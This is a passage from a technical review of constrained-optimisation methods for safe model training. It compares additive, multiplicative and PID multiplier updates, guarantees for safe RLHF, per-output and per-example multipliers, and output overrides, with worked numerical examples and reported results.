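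### What a network cannot represent

The one-shot multiplier is correct for a model that can produce any distribution. A network trained with that multiplier may have a different expected cost, which the one-shot method does not correct. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, therefore adjust the multiplier between rounds of training. Their "multi-shot" method starts from the one-shot multiplier, trains the model, measures cost on the trained model's own outputs, updates the multiplier additively and trains again.

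They also bound the error caused by the network's limits. Let ν be the parametrisation gap, defined so that for every possible distribution, some setting of the weights comes within ν of it on every prompt. This closeness applies both to the sum of absolute differences in probability and to drift. Let A be the largest absolute value of the reward or constraint function, and L the largest curvature of the dual function. If training finds the best weights for the one-shot multiplier λ*, the model's expected constraint value differs from that of the ideal constrained model by at most

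√(2L·(A + β + A·λ*)·ν).

The square root makes this condition hard to meet. In the 10% example, where L is at most 1/4, A is about 1 and λ* is 2.40, ν must be below about 0.00005 to guarantee a violation rate within one percentage point of the target. Zhang and colleagues argue that a small gap is reasonable because very large networks can approximate almost any function. But the definition requires one set of weights to match an arbitrary distribution on all prompts at once, and their experiments trained only low-rank adapters, a small set of added weights.

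The corresponding bound for the multi-shot method has an extra term because the multiplier that is best for the network can differ from λ*. Even when the two multipliers are equal, the bound is at least twice as large. The theory therefore does not show that repeated adjustment helps, and the evidence that it does comes from experiments.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods using Huang and colleagues' base model and scoring models. Both methods trained for four passes over the data, but the multi-shot method updated the multiplier between passes, using 600 prompts with 64 outputs each. Gains are again relative to the base model.

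| Required safety gain | Safety, one-shot | Safety, multi-shot | Helpfulness, one-shot | Helpfulness, multi-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 | 3.47 | 7.33 | 9.27 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 3.47 | 7.48 | 9.27 |
| 5 | 2.29 | 5.76 | 7.25 | 9.77 |
| 6 | 5.23 | 6.15 | 8.43 | 8.85 |
| 7 | 6.50 | 7.14 | 6.93 | 8.63 |
| 8 | 9.29 | 8.73 | 4.39 | 7.04 |
| 9 | 9.57 | 11.42 | 4.27 | 6.88 |

The multi-shot model met six of the seven requirements and the one-shot model only two. On average, the multi-shot gain differed from the required gain by 0.74 and the one-shot gain by 1.52. Multi-shot models were also more helpful at every setting. At a required gain of 9, however, the multi-shot model overshot by 2.4 and the one-shot model by only 0.6. The multi-shot results for required gains of 3 and 4 are identical, including their confidence intervals, so they may come from a single model.

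Zhang and colleagues got much worse one-shot results than Huang and colleagues. They required a gain of 3 and got 0.35, while Huang and colleagues predicted a gain of 2.82 and achieved between 2.49 and 3.07. The two groups used different batch sizes and numbers of passes over the data. Calculating a multiplier in advance evidently does not guarantee that training will reach the predicted value, so a trainer still has to measure the finished model.

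Generating and scoring new outputs added about two and a half hours to each multi-shot run, bringing the total to about six hours. Zhang and colleagues also trained a LLaMA2-7B model with separate requirements for harmlessness and humour. With a required gain of 0.5 on each, the model gained 0.54 and 0.56. With requirements of 0.3 for harmlessness and 1.2 for humour, it fell short on both, at 0.18 and 0.94. Stricter requirements generally reduced the gain in helpfulness, from 1.11 when both were 0.2 to slightly below zero when both were 1.0.

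## Step size: overshoot, oscillation and recovery

A trainer who adjusts the multiplier during training has to choose a step size η. If η is too small, violations persist for a long time. If it is too large, the multiplier keeps overshooting the correct value λ*.

The simplest case to analyse is a model that fully re-optimises after every change in λ. Expected cost then falls at rate V/β as λ rises, where V is the variance of cost among outputs to the same prompt. Write v for V/β at λ*. Near λ*, the constraint value is about −v·(λ − λ*), so one update multiplies the error λ − λ* by

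additive: 1 − ηv

multiplicative: 1 − ηλ*v

log-gradient: 1 − ηλ*²v.

If this factor is between 0 and 1, λ approaches λ* from one side. If it is between −1 and 0, λ overshoots λ* in every round, but by less each time. If it is below −1, the overshoots grow.

In the earlier example, the base model violates the constraint 10% of the time, and a tolerance of 1% with β = 1 gives λ* = 2.40. V is then 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so the largest stable η is about 202 for the additive rule, 84 for the multiplicative rule and 35 for the log-gradient rule. Only the multiplicative rule's limit is independent of the units of reward, so these limits do not rank the rules. At β = 0.1, for example, they are 20, 84 and 351.

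A fairer comparison uses step sizes at which every rule shrinks the error by 10% per round near λ*. The last three columns of the table give the number of updates in the same example at β = 1.

| Rule | Matched η | From λ = 0.01 until violations fall below 2% | From λ = 1 until violations fall below 2% | From λ = 24 down to 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 10.1 | 5 | 4 | 190 |
| Multiplicative | 4.2 | 22 | 7 | 39 |
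| Log-gradient | 1.76 | 670 | 13 | 9 |

The additive rule rises fastest from a small start and falls slowest from a high value. It falls slowly because a violation rate cannot be negative, so g is never below −0.01, while at the start of training it is +0.09. The additive multiplier can therefore rise nine times as fast as it can fall, and a stricter tolerance makes the imbalance worse. At η = 101, the fastest setting near λ*, the first update from zero takes λ to 9.1, and each later round lowers it by at most 1. The other two rules take larger steps when λ is large, so they recover from overshoot sooner.

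The additive rule's quick start also depends on knowing the scale of the reward. Suppose rewards and β are a hundred times larger than the trainer assumed, so λ* is 240, but η and the starting value of 0.01 stay the same. The additive rule then takes about 600 updates instead of 5 to bring violations below 2%. The multiplicative rule takes about a dozen more updates than before. The log-gradient rule becomes unstable, because each update near λ* multiplies the error by about −9.

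### Floors and ceilings

The multiplicative rule recovers slowly after a long safe period. Suppose 9,000 rounds of harmless prompts produce no violations, and then the prompts change to ones on which the unpenalised model violates the constraint 10% of the time. Each safe round multiplied λ by exp(−0.01η), and each new round can multiply it by at most exp(0.09η), so λ needs at least 1,000 rounds to regain its old value, whatever η is. The log-gradient rule has the same problem when steps are small, while the additive multiplier recovers in a few rounds.

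A floor on λ solves this problem. With a floor of 0.01, the multiplicative rule brings violations below 2% in the 22 updates shown in the table, however long the safe period lasted. The floor slightly penalises a model that needs no penalty, which lowers expected reward minus β times drift by about λ²V/(2β). With V = 0.09, this loss is 0.0000045 at a floor of 0.01 and 0.00045 at a floor of 0.1. Both losses are negligible, though the higher floor shortens recovery by only about six rounds.

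A ceiling on the multiplier limits the damage when raising it further cannot stop the violations, as when no model can meet the limit. The ceiling has to be above λ*, but trainers seldom know the Slater margin that would guarantee this. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the ceiling by experiment, for agents that adjust their multiplier during deployment. The procedure tries eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and keeps the largest one up to which average return stays above 75% of its unpenalised level. The ceilings ranged from 1 to 30 across five environments. The average multiplier peaked at 25% to 46% of its ceiling, usually within the first three episodes, and then declined slowly. Because this rule is based on how much a penalty reduces return and not on how large a penalty the constraint needs, it could set the ceiling too low for a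 strict limit.

The way a multiplier is capped also affects how quickly it recovers. Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) used constraints to prevent reward over-optimisation, in which outputs get worse as their reward model scores rise. They combined several reward models, found the score at which each stopped being a useful guide, and used multipliers to keep training from pushing scores past those points. They bounded the multipliers with a tanh function, which made them slow to come down. A clipped multiplier can leave its ceiling at full speed as soon as the violation changes sign.

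### Noise from finite batches

The calculations so far assume that the trainer knows the violation rate exactly. When the true rate is 1%, an estimate from 100 outputs has a standard error of about one percentage point, as large as the rate itself. Each update passes part of this error on to λ.

At the matched step sizes, this noise makes λ fluctuate around 2.40 with a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the true violation rate fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.23 percentage points. If η is large enough to halve the error each round, the standard deviations rise to about 0.58 for λ and 0.57 percentage points for the violation rate. These figures are the same for all three rules because, near λ*, the rules differ only in their effective step size. A batch of 10,000 outputs reduces the fluctuations tenfold.

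The rules lead to slightly different long-run violation rates. If the multiplier stays bounded and away from zero, the additive and multiplicative rules force the average of g to zero, while the log-gradient rule forces the average of λ·g to zero. Since λ tends to be high when violations are rare, rounds with few violations count for more in that second average, and the plain violation rate ends up above its tolerance. The excess is small in the example, where the rate is about 1.02% at the slower setting and 1.14% at the faster one.

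### The model lags behind the price

In real training, the model takes only a few gradient steps between updates of the multiplier. Suppose it closes a fraction κ of the gap to its best response in each round. Near λ*, the additive rule then gives

g_{t+1} = (1 − κ)·g_t − κv·(λ_t − λ*)

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η·g_t.

Trying solutions proportional to μ^t leads to

μ² − (2 − κ)·μ + 1 − κ + κηv = 0.

The multiplier oscillates when ηv exceeds κ/4, because the roots are then complex. The oscillations grow when ηv exceeds 1. For the other two rules, the same thresholds apply with λ*v or λ*²v in place of v.

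At the matched step size, ηv = 0.1, if the model closes 5% of the gap per round, the multiplier oscillates around λ* with a period of about 93 rounds, and each swing is about 12% as large as the one a full cycle before. A model that re-optimised completely would not overshoot at this step size. For the lagging model, avoiding oscillation requires a step eight times smaller, which also slows the response to new violations.

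Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, show such a cycle in a simulated robot task, where cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training. The multiplier trailed the cost by a quarter of a cycle because the additive rule keeps raising λ until the violation reaches zero. As a result, λ peaks just as the model becomes safe and then pushes it further than necessary. Convergence proofs usually avoid the problem by assuming that the multiplier moves much more slowly than the model, but Stooke and colleagues point out that many versions of the model may then violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

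### PID control

In control engineering, the additive rule is integral control, because λ is proportional to the accumulated error. Stooke and colleagues add two terms to make a PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller:

λ = max(0, K_P·g + K_I·(accumulated violation) + K_D·(latest rise in cost)).

The proportional term raises the multiplier as soon as a violation begins and stops contributing when the violation ends. The derivative term responds to increases in the constrained quantity even before it reaches the limit. With K_P = K_D = 0, the controller reduces to the additive rule with η = K_I.

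In the lag model above, a proportional term multiplies the damping by 1 + vK_P. Removing the oscillation in the example requires a K_P of about 185, which is about 18 times K_I. A coefficient that large also amplifies noise. With batches of 100 outputs, sampling error alone would move λ by about 1.8 from round to round, while the correct value of λ is 2.4. Sohrabi and colleagues (2024) proposed νPI, a controller that applies the proportional term to a moving average of the violations. They proved that it includes common momentum methods as special cases, and reported that it steadied multipliers where momentum did not.

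Stooke and colleagues reported that PID updates gave the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, and were less sensitive to settings. Later comparisons are less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and plain Lagrangian updates, even after considerable tuning. On a task with a simulated car, the two had the same average task score. PID had a lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7), but the worst 1% of its episodes had costs of at least 83, compared with 64 for plain Lagrangian updates.

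*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared the two rules on nine tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five runs per task. The table gives the average reward near the end of training, excluding the highest and lowest quarters of the values, with the cost in brackets.

| Task | Type | Additive | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Locomotion | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,190 (25.3) |
| Humanoid | Locomotion | 6,415 (25.5) | 6,417 (26.4) |
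| HalfCheetah | Locomotion | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) |
| Hopper | Locomotion | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) |
| Swimmer | Locomotion | 64 (30.5) | 67 (24.7) |
| PointGoal | Navigation | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) |
| CarGoal | Navigation | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) |
| PointButton | Navigation | 9.1 (24.1) | 1.4 (24.0) |
| CarButton | Navigation | 0.5 (25.8) | −1.4 (32.7) |

PID matched or beat the additive rule's reward on every locomotion task but lost most of the reward on the navigation tasks. One set of coefficients may not suit both types of task. Tuning seems harder still with several constraints. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID coefficients similar to those of Stooke and colleagues and found that only a narrow range of them tracked the limits stably.

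Belouadah and colleagues propose a different correction that also acts immediately. When the model violates the constraint, they add α·g/|s|² to the multiplier, where s is the slope of the constraint and α lies between 0 and 1. This is the Polyak step described earlier, scaled down by α. The correction is larger where the constraint is flat and smaller where it is steep, because a large step on a steep constraint would overshoot. The underlying multiplier still follows the additive rule.

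They also measured how long the average cost took to return to its limit after a violation. In three locomotion tasks, their method took 2.3 to 4.2 training epochs where the constraint was flat and 5.3 to 7.5 where it was steep. It had the highest reward among the methods that met the limit on all four navigation tasks. They used α = 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation, so this method also needed different settings for the two types of task.

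*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller that estimates and compensates for outside disturbances. It reports less oscillation than earlier methods, though only in simulation, and describes PID as a special case in form.

### Is adjusting the multiplier worth the trouble?

A fixed multiplier cannot oscillate, and in theory one set to λ* should match an adaptive run that converges. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tested this in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using four robot navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. They trained agents at many fixed multipliers, averaged ten runs, and took λ* to be the value where the cost curve crossed the limit.

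λ* varied between tasks, and higher multipliers gave lower return. The additive rule matched the best fixed multiplier on two tasks, Circle and Goal, and beat it on the other two, Button and Push. Spoor and colleagues attribute the better results to a very different course of learning. Perhaps an agent learns more when the penalty starts low, because it can master the task before it has to limit violations. The adaptive rule in Safe RLHF also did better than fixed weights, though the comparison was less controlled.

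Spoor and colleagues also found that additively updated multipliers often oscillated and that PID could reduce the oscillation. But PID was sensitive to its coefficients and did not consistently give better or more stable results. Their experiments used small control policies trained from scratch. A language model starts from a capable base model, so it may gain less from an early period of low penalties.

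### Guarantees for language-model training

Recent papers give guarantees for language-model alignment in which the model and the multiplier take turns updating. Their theorems use additive multipliers.

In each of K rounds, Du and colleagues train a model, estimate its expected cost from human judgments of whether outputs are safe, and add η times that estimate to the multiplier. They keep the multiplier between zero and 2ρ, where ρ is an upper bound on λ* obtained from the Slater margin. For a model picked at random from all K rounds, the theorem bounds both the expected violation and the expected shortfall in the objective (reward minus drift penalty) by terms of order 1/√K, plus errors from the limited preference data and safety labels. The theorem's step size is proportional to the starting multiplier, so a small starting value weakens the guarantee. Starting at 0.01ρ makes the 1/√K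 part of the violation bound about 240 times larger than starting at the best value, 1.4ρ.

In their experiments, Du and colleagues replaced the human judgments needed for multiplier updates. One version kept λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4. Another started from the model trained at λ = 2 and used a published cost model to adjust λ, which took less than an hour and improved the results considerably. The second version also had extra training and extra information about cost, so the gain may not come from adapting λ. Beaver-v3 still performed better on the Safe RLHF project's test set.

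*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* gives a convergence guarantee for the last model, which is usually the one a developer deploys. The method is "optimistic", meaning that the model and the multipliers are each updated using a prediction of the other's next value. If the model can represent any output distribution, the distance to the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. For a neural network, the guarantee is only that the last model ends up near the solution. How near depends on errors in the updates and on the smallest probability that the model gives to any output.

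The argument for optimistic updates begins with a game whose payoff is the product of the two players' choices. If both players take plain gradient steps at the same time, they spiral away from the solution, however small the steps. Alignment with a drift penalty is easier than this game because the penalty damps the motion. In the paper's two-answer example, one answer earns a reward of 1, the model is allowed to give it at most 30% of the time, and β = 0.05. Plain updates with η = 0.6 diverge, while the optimistic method converges.

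In this example, V is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and v is 4.2, so ηv is 2.52, well above the lag model's limit of 1. Near the solution, the error grows by about 2% per round when both players update simultaneously. With η below about 0.24, the plain updates would converge too. The example shows that optimism allows larger steps, but not that plain updates always fail.

The optimistic correction for the multiplier is closely related to PID control. It replaces g_t by 2g_t − g_{t−1}, and so

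λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η·g_t + η·(g_t − g_{t−1}).

The last term sums over rounds to η times the latest violation, so the update is a proportional–integral controller with K_P = K_I = η. In the two-answer example, applying the correction to the multiplier alone turns the 2% growth in the error into a decrease of about 1% per round.

The paper's experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model departs from the theorem by applying the corrected gradient to ln λ. The description does not specify whether that gradient includes the factor λ, so the rule could be an optimistic form of either the multiplicative or the log-gradient update. The optimistic run met the safety constraint with competitive reward, while the plain run ended less safe. However, the step sizes were deliberately large, to put the plain method in its unstable range, so comparison with a plain run using well-chosen steps would have been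 a harder test of the optimistic method.

*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also uses additive steps and caps the multiplier at 2/((1 − δ)·ξ), where ξ is the Slater margin and δ is the discount factor, the weight on each step relative to the one before. Its first algorithm bounds the average loss of reward, and the amount by which the average over T rounds violates the constraint, by order 1/√T plus errors from human judgments and from cutting conversations short. Reaching 1/√T overall requires the number of people judging each comparison to grow like T·ln T. Ignoring constants, 10,000 rounds would require about 92,000 people per comparison.

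The second algorithm needs fewer comparisons, but its rate is T^(−1/4). The tests used a random simulated environment with 10 states and 4 actions. For the first algorithm, 64 simulated judges did nearly as well as 256, and the violation hardly depended on the number of judges. The bound may therefore be pessimistic, although the test environment is very different from a language model.

None of these theorems covers the update λ·exp(ηg). For that update, the regret bound covers only a random mixture of fully trained models, and the stability limit of 2/(λ*v) applies close to λ* when the model fully re-optimises. There is no guarantee here for the final version of a neural network trained at the same time as a multiplicative multiplier, and no direct comparison with the additive rule on a language model.

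### Zero violation by other means

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, October 2026) combines exponential weight updates with a guarantee of zero violation, but the weights are on the objectives, not the constraints. The agent has several objectives, such as speed and energy use, and separate limits on cost. The entropic update, a close relative of the exponentiated-gradient rule, gives more weight to objectives that are further below their best achievable values. Exponential updates also move the policy towards higher reward.

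The algorithm enforces the constraints through two other steps. It first projects the updated policy onto the set of policies that could satisfy the limits under optimistic cost estimates. It then calculates a pessimistic upper bound on the policy's cost. If that bound is above the limit, the agent sometimes runs a known safe policy instead, just often enough to bring the average bound down to the limit. For example, if the limit is 0.01, the upper bound is 0.04 and the safe policy has zero cost, the agent runs the safe policy in 75% of episodes. This controls the expected cost over the random choice of policy, so an episode that uses the learned policy can still exceed the limit.

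With high probability, this keeps expected violation at zero throughout learning, and the loss in performance is of order 1/√T. The agent must know in advance a policy that strictly satisfies the limits, and that policy's costs. Li and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if the agent must estimate those costs. If it must also find the safe policy, total violation is bounded by a constant. Ensuring safety loosens the performance bound, which contains a factor of one over the square of the safe policy's margin when each constraint applies to a single step. At a margin of 0.01, this factor is 10,000.

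## 2021 to 2026: from constraints on averages to constraints on every output

A developer who bans a model from revealing home addresses needs to know whether any output will contain one. A bound on total violation during training limits only the average violation, so individual outputs could still contain addresses. Since 2021, several research groups have therefore given each output, training example or situation its own multiplier.

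### What a bound on total violation implies for one output

One can apply the online theory to language-model training by taking the learner's choice π_t to be an output distribution. The loss is then β times drift minus expected reward, and g_t is expected cost minus the tolerance. Expected cost is linear in π_t, but generally not convex in the network's weights, which training adjusts. For example, suppose a toy network with weights w₁ and w₂ has log-odds of a leak equal to 3 − w₁w₂. It leaks 0.25% of the time at (3, 3) and (−3, −3), but 95% of the time at their midpoint, (0, 0).

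Suppose an idealised learner meets the CCV bound anyway. With G = D = 1, the exponential penalty allows a CCV of 790,000 over 100 million rounds, or 0.0079 per round. At a tolerance of 1%, a random mixture of all the versions then leaks at most 1.79% of the time, which could mean 17,900 addresses in a million outputs. At most a fifth of the versions can leak more than 5% of the time, since each of those adds over 0.04 to CCV, but the last version may be one of them.

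Setting the tolerance to zero does not turn a constraint on the average into a constraint on every output. For a 99% chance that a million outputs contain no address, the leak rate must be about one in 100 million. The bound on the average leak rate falls to that level only after about 4 × 10²⁰ rounds.

A model that meets its tolerance in training can also exceed it on new prompts. For example, a model meets its tolerance if it always leaks on the 1% of training prompts that ask outright for an address and never on others. If a fifth of users' prompts ask outright for an address, the deployed model leaks 20% of the time.

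A trainer could instead impose one constraint per prompt. The multiplicative rule seems well suited to this because its regret bound grows slowly with the number of constraints. But the trainer would have to measure every constraint in every round, and each constraint would still apply to an average over the model's possible outputs for that prompt. The methods researchers have built for single cases all update their multipliers additively.

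### A multiplier for each output

Kumar, Malmi and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints*, introduced MuCoCO, which leaves the model's weights alone and optimises the text of one output. It looks for the likeliest text y that meets a set of limits f_i(y) ≤ ε_i. One limit might require a classifier to give the text at least a 50% probability of being formal. The method works as follows:

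1. Represent each position in the text by a probability distribution over the vocabulary, uniform at first.
2. Compute the gradient of −ln p(y|x) + Σ λ_i·(f_i(y) − ε_i) with respect to these probabilities.
3. Multiply each probability by exp(−50 × its gradient), and rescale so that each position's probabilities sum to one.
4. Add twice each violation to its multiplier, with a floor at zero.
5. Repeat for 100 steps, then keep the version that met the most limits, choosing the likeliest if several tie.

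Step 3 updates the tokens with exponentiated gradient, but step 4 updates the multipliers with the additive rule. To damp oscillation, MuCoCO also adds the current violation to the penalty weight, like the proportional term of a PID controller.

In early experiments, the optimiser quickly satisfied the classifier constraints by producing disfluent text. MuCoCO therefore starts with limits loose enough for the text to meet them all, and tightens them between steps 40 and 80. It repeats the search for 11 output lengths and returns the most likely text that meets every limit. If none does, it returns the most likely text anyway, even though that text violates at least one limit.

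When the task was to rewrite informal sentences, the formality constraint raised the share of formal outputs from 78% to 93%, while the share of fluent outputs fell from 91% to 89%. Translation was a harder test, with 1,360 French subtitles whose ordinary English translations were all informal. In the table, BLEU measures word overlap with a human translation, and FUDGE is an earlier method that adjusts token probabilities from left to right.

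| Method | Formal outputs | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 0% | 42.1 |
| FUDGE | 6% | 39.2 |
| MuCoCO, formality constraint | 30% | 37.5 |
| MuCoCO, formality and similar meaning | 23% | 39.8 |

Although MuCoCO gives each output its own multiplier, at least 70% of its translations remained informal. A different classifier from the one used in the search judged the translations, so some of those judged informal may have met the search's limit. Part of the drop in BLEU is harmless, because formal rephrasing reduces word overlap with the reference translations. The search took about 90 minutes for 1,200 sentences, compared with two to five minutes for ordinary decoding.

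*Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) turned the search into a sampler called MuCoLa. It adjusts token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, which takes far less memory than adjusting a distribution over the whole vocabulary. Each step adds random noise and then moves every vector to the nearest token's embedding. The noise makes repeated runs give different texts. The multipliers again follow a damped additive rule. Once the text satisfies the constraints, they fall towards zero, and the model's probabilities guide the rest of the search.

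Kumar and his co-authors tested MuCoLa on 10,000 harmless prompts with GPT-2 Large, generating 25 continuations for each. The constraint required each continuation to have a toxicity probability of at most 1% according to their classifier. By a separate scorer's ratings, 8.8% of prompts had at least one toxic continuation, down from 52.0% without the constraint. At least 0.35% of all outputs were therefore still toxic. Perplexity, which is higher for text to which another language model assigns lower probability, rose from 25.5 to 29.9. The strongest competing method produced toxic continuations for 11.8% of prompts and had a perplexity of 38.2.

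MuCoLa did better when a program could check the constraint exactly. It included all four or five required words in 99.7% of outputs. When the constraints conflicted, as with a positive sentence that had to contain a typically negative word, it failed about 90% of the time. Raising a multiplier increases the penalty for a violation, but the search may still find no text that complies. MuCoLa also took 15 to 20 times as long as ordinary decoding.

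A multiplier applied during decoding can be shared across outputs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* calibrates one multiplier to a limit on expected cost. This multiplier corresponds to the solution of the average-constraint problem if the decoder samples several complete outputs and picks the best, but it is only a heuristic if the decoder applies it token by token.

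### A multiplier for each training example

Optimising every output separately slows a deployed model. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) moved the multipliers into supervised fine-tuning, with one for each training example. In their safety experiment, the model's probability of giving a standard refusal has a lower limit on every unsafe prompt and an upper limit on every harmless one. Subject to these limits, training minimises the model's drift on harmless prompts from a helpful but unsafe base model.

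Let v_i be the violation on example i, negative when the example meets its limit. The example's penalty has the weight

max(0, λ_i + 2αv_i),

where α is a fixed constant. The first term is the multiplier and the second comes from a penalty on the squared violation, a combination known as an augmented Lagrangian. It gives guarantees for some non-convex problems where the ordinary Lagrangian fails. While the weight is positive, the multiplier follows the additive update λ_i + ηv_i. If an example meets its limit by so much that the weight is zero, the multiplier shrinks by a fraction η/(2α). Each batch updates only its own examples' multipliers, with violations that the training step has already computed.

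The next table gives the average constraint value over the worst 5% of test examples. The units differ between tasks, and lower is better.

| Task | Fixed penalty | Average constraint | Per-example multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing unsafe prompts | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Deciding when to call a tool | 16 | 18 | 9.4 |
| Ranking search results | 105 | 120 | 2.4 |

On the ranking task, tightening the average constraint or increasing the fixed penalty did little to improve the worst cases. Both changes mainly pushed easy examples further inside their limits.

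In the tool task, the average constraint improved one kind of decision but worsened another. Under that constraint, a model with a billion parameters scored 87.1 out of 100 at recognising requests it could not fulfil, but only 60.2 at asking for missing information. With per-example multipliers, the scores were 79.1 and 77.2. CPO, an ordinary preference-training method, still had a higher average over all categories, at 80.1 against 78.5.

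In the safety experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with per-example constraints refused 99.8% of held-out unsafe prompts. A published cost model rated 96.6% of the Llama model's answers to prompts from another data set as harmless. On ordinary instructions, an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's 45.0% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss.

The multipliers may contribute little to these results. With the reported settings, α = 1,000 and η = 1, an example that violates its limit by 0.1 gets a weight of 200 from the squared penalty. Over ten passes through the data, the same violation would raise its multiplier by only 1. A run with the squared penalty alone would show how much the multipliers add.

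A constraint on every example is also weaker than a constraint on every output. Hounie and colleagues set a minimum for the refusal's average log-probability per token. At −0.24, one of the values they tried, a 20-token refusal needs a total probability of only exp(−4.8), or 0.8%. The model may also refuse using different wording, but the constraint does not require it to.

The model may be unable to meet the limits on some examples, and the multipliers for those limits would then grow without bound. Hounie and colleagues therefore let training loosen individual limits, with a penalty for doing so. In the safety experiment, enough loosening raised the preference rate to 49.9%, close to parity with the base model, but made the model less safe.

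A new prompt has no multiplier of its own, so its safety depends on what the model learned from other prompts. With an earlier safety data set, different training methods led to different violations on training prompts but almost identical results on test prompts. Hounie and colleagues then switched to about 12,000 examples from a larger collection, keeping only those on which all the human labellers agreed.

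### A network that sets the multiplier

A robot moving through continuous space rarely meets exactly the same state twice, so a stored list of multipliers is of little use. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a second neural network that takes the robot's current state and outputs a multiplier λ(x). The network can assign multipliers to states it has never seen, but this generalisation also makes training unstable.

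Earlier multiplier networks used gradient ascent, which applies the additive update to the network's weights, so a change meant for one state also affects similar states. Suppose a hazardous state exceeds its limit by 1, a nearby safe state is 0.1 inside its limit, and 90% of any change at one state carries over to the other. A step of size η raises the hazardous state's multiplier by 0.91η and the safe state's by 0.8η, whereas a separate multiplier for the safe state would have fallen by 0.1η.

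The robot then becomes too cautious near hazards. As it avoids them, they disappear from its recent experience, and the network can stop assigning them high multipliers. The robot drifts back toward the hazards, violates the constraint, and the cycle repeats. A single multiplier also overshoots when the model lags behind it, but with a network each overshoot affects neighbouring states as well.

Zhang and his co-authors address this in two ways. They add a squared penalty that responds immediately to violations, and they train the network by regression towards an explicit target for each state:

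target = max(0, λ(x) + ρ·F(x)).

F(x) is the expected discounted future cost from state x, and ρ sets the strength of the squared penalty. The target is again an additive update. The target specifies a value for the safe state as well as the hazardous one, so the regression can correct changes that spread too far. The algorithm updates the multiplier network once every 200 policy steps. While violations remain large, it raises ρ by 1% at a time, to at most 5.

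On eight simulated robot tasks with five runs each, this method balanced reward and cost best overall among the eight algorithms compared. A version that kept the squared penalty but used gradient ascent for the multiplier network oscillated more, so the regression step contributes to the stability. Maps of the learned multipliers showed that, at high speeds, the older type of network gave almost every position a high multiplier, while the new one still separated obstacles from open space.

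The convergence proof assumes that the network can represent any multiplier function exactly and that expected future cost is convex in the policy at every state. Neither assumption holds for neural networks in general. The experiments used a limit of 0.1 on F(x) instead of 0 to avoid excessive caution. This limit permits a 10% chance of one immediate violation from every state, so even this state-by-state constraint limits only an average over what happens next.

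### Overriding the output

A check outside the model can block a violation without changing the model. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of check with a multiplier on simulated balancing tasks. The agent chooses a control action and how long to hold it, and earns more reward for holding it longer. Before each action, a simple physical model predicts the next tilt angle. If the predicted angle passes a threshold, a conventional controller takes over at the shortest update interval.

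The multiplier-trained agent used the same prediction, but a predicted violation only reduced its reward by the multiplier λ, which followed a clipped additive update with η = 0.01 and a tolerance of 1%. The table gives the share of time steps in which this agent's actual tilt passed the threshold, averaged over three training runs. The last two columns give the average interval between updates for each agent's best saved version.

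| Task | Violations, best version | Violations, final version | Interval with multiplier | Interval with override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 7.95% | 43.49% | 0.304 s | 0.385 s |
| Cart-pole | 0.00% | 0.26% | 0.149 s | 0.308 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 35.40% | 59.35% | 0.188 s | 0.281 s |

Haroon and colleagues report that the override had zero violations on all three tasks "by construction". The override also allowed longer intervals, because the agent could explore them without risking a fall. The multiplier's low violation figures on cart-pole mean little, because an episode ends as soon as the pole passes the threshold, which prevents further violations. Many episodes of the final version ended early.

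The proof shows that, in a linear approximation of the physics, a combined measure of distance from balance does not grow when the backup controller intervenes. The tilt angle alone can still increase for a while, so the proof does not rule out passing the threshold. On a more complex three-dimensional quadrotor, where the proof does not apply, an agent trained with a multiplier also had zero violations and held its actions about as long as the agent with the override.

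An override and a multiplier work well together because the override blocks violations as they occur, while the multiplier trains the model to trigger the override less often. Haroon and colleagues already combine an override with a fixed penalty, subtracting 100 from the reward whenever the override activates during training. Removing both the override and the penalty shortened the intervals by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84 on the three tasks.

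If the penalty is adaptive, the trainer must penalize attempted violations. An active override prevents any violation from being completed, so a multiplier based on completed violations would keep falling. With η = 4.2 and a tolerance of 1%, the multiplicative rule would halve it about every 17 rounds, and the model would come to rely entirely on the override.

For a language model, the override could be a checker that reads each finished output and replaces bad ones with a refusal. Suppose it catches 99% of violations and wrongly replaces 1% of good outputs. If the model violates the constraint in 10% of its outputs, 0.1% of the answers users receive contain a violation, and the checker replaces 10.8% of outputs. If training first lowers the violation rate to 1%, these figures fall to 0.01% and 2.0%.

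This gain disappears if the trainer uses the same checker to measure cost. With constant reward, training then removes only violations that the checker would have caught anyway, and about 0.11% of answers still contain a violation, so the cost model and the checker need to make different mistakes.

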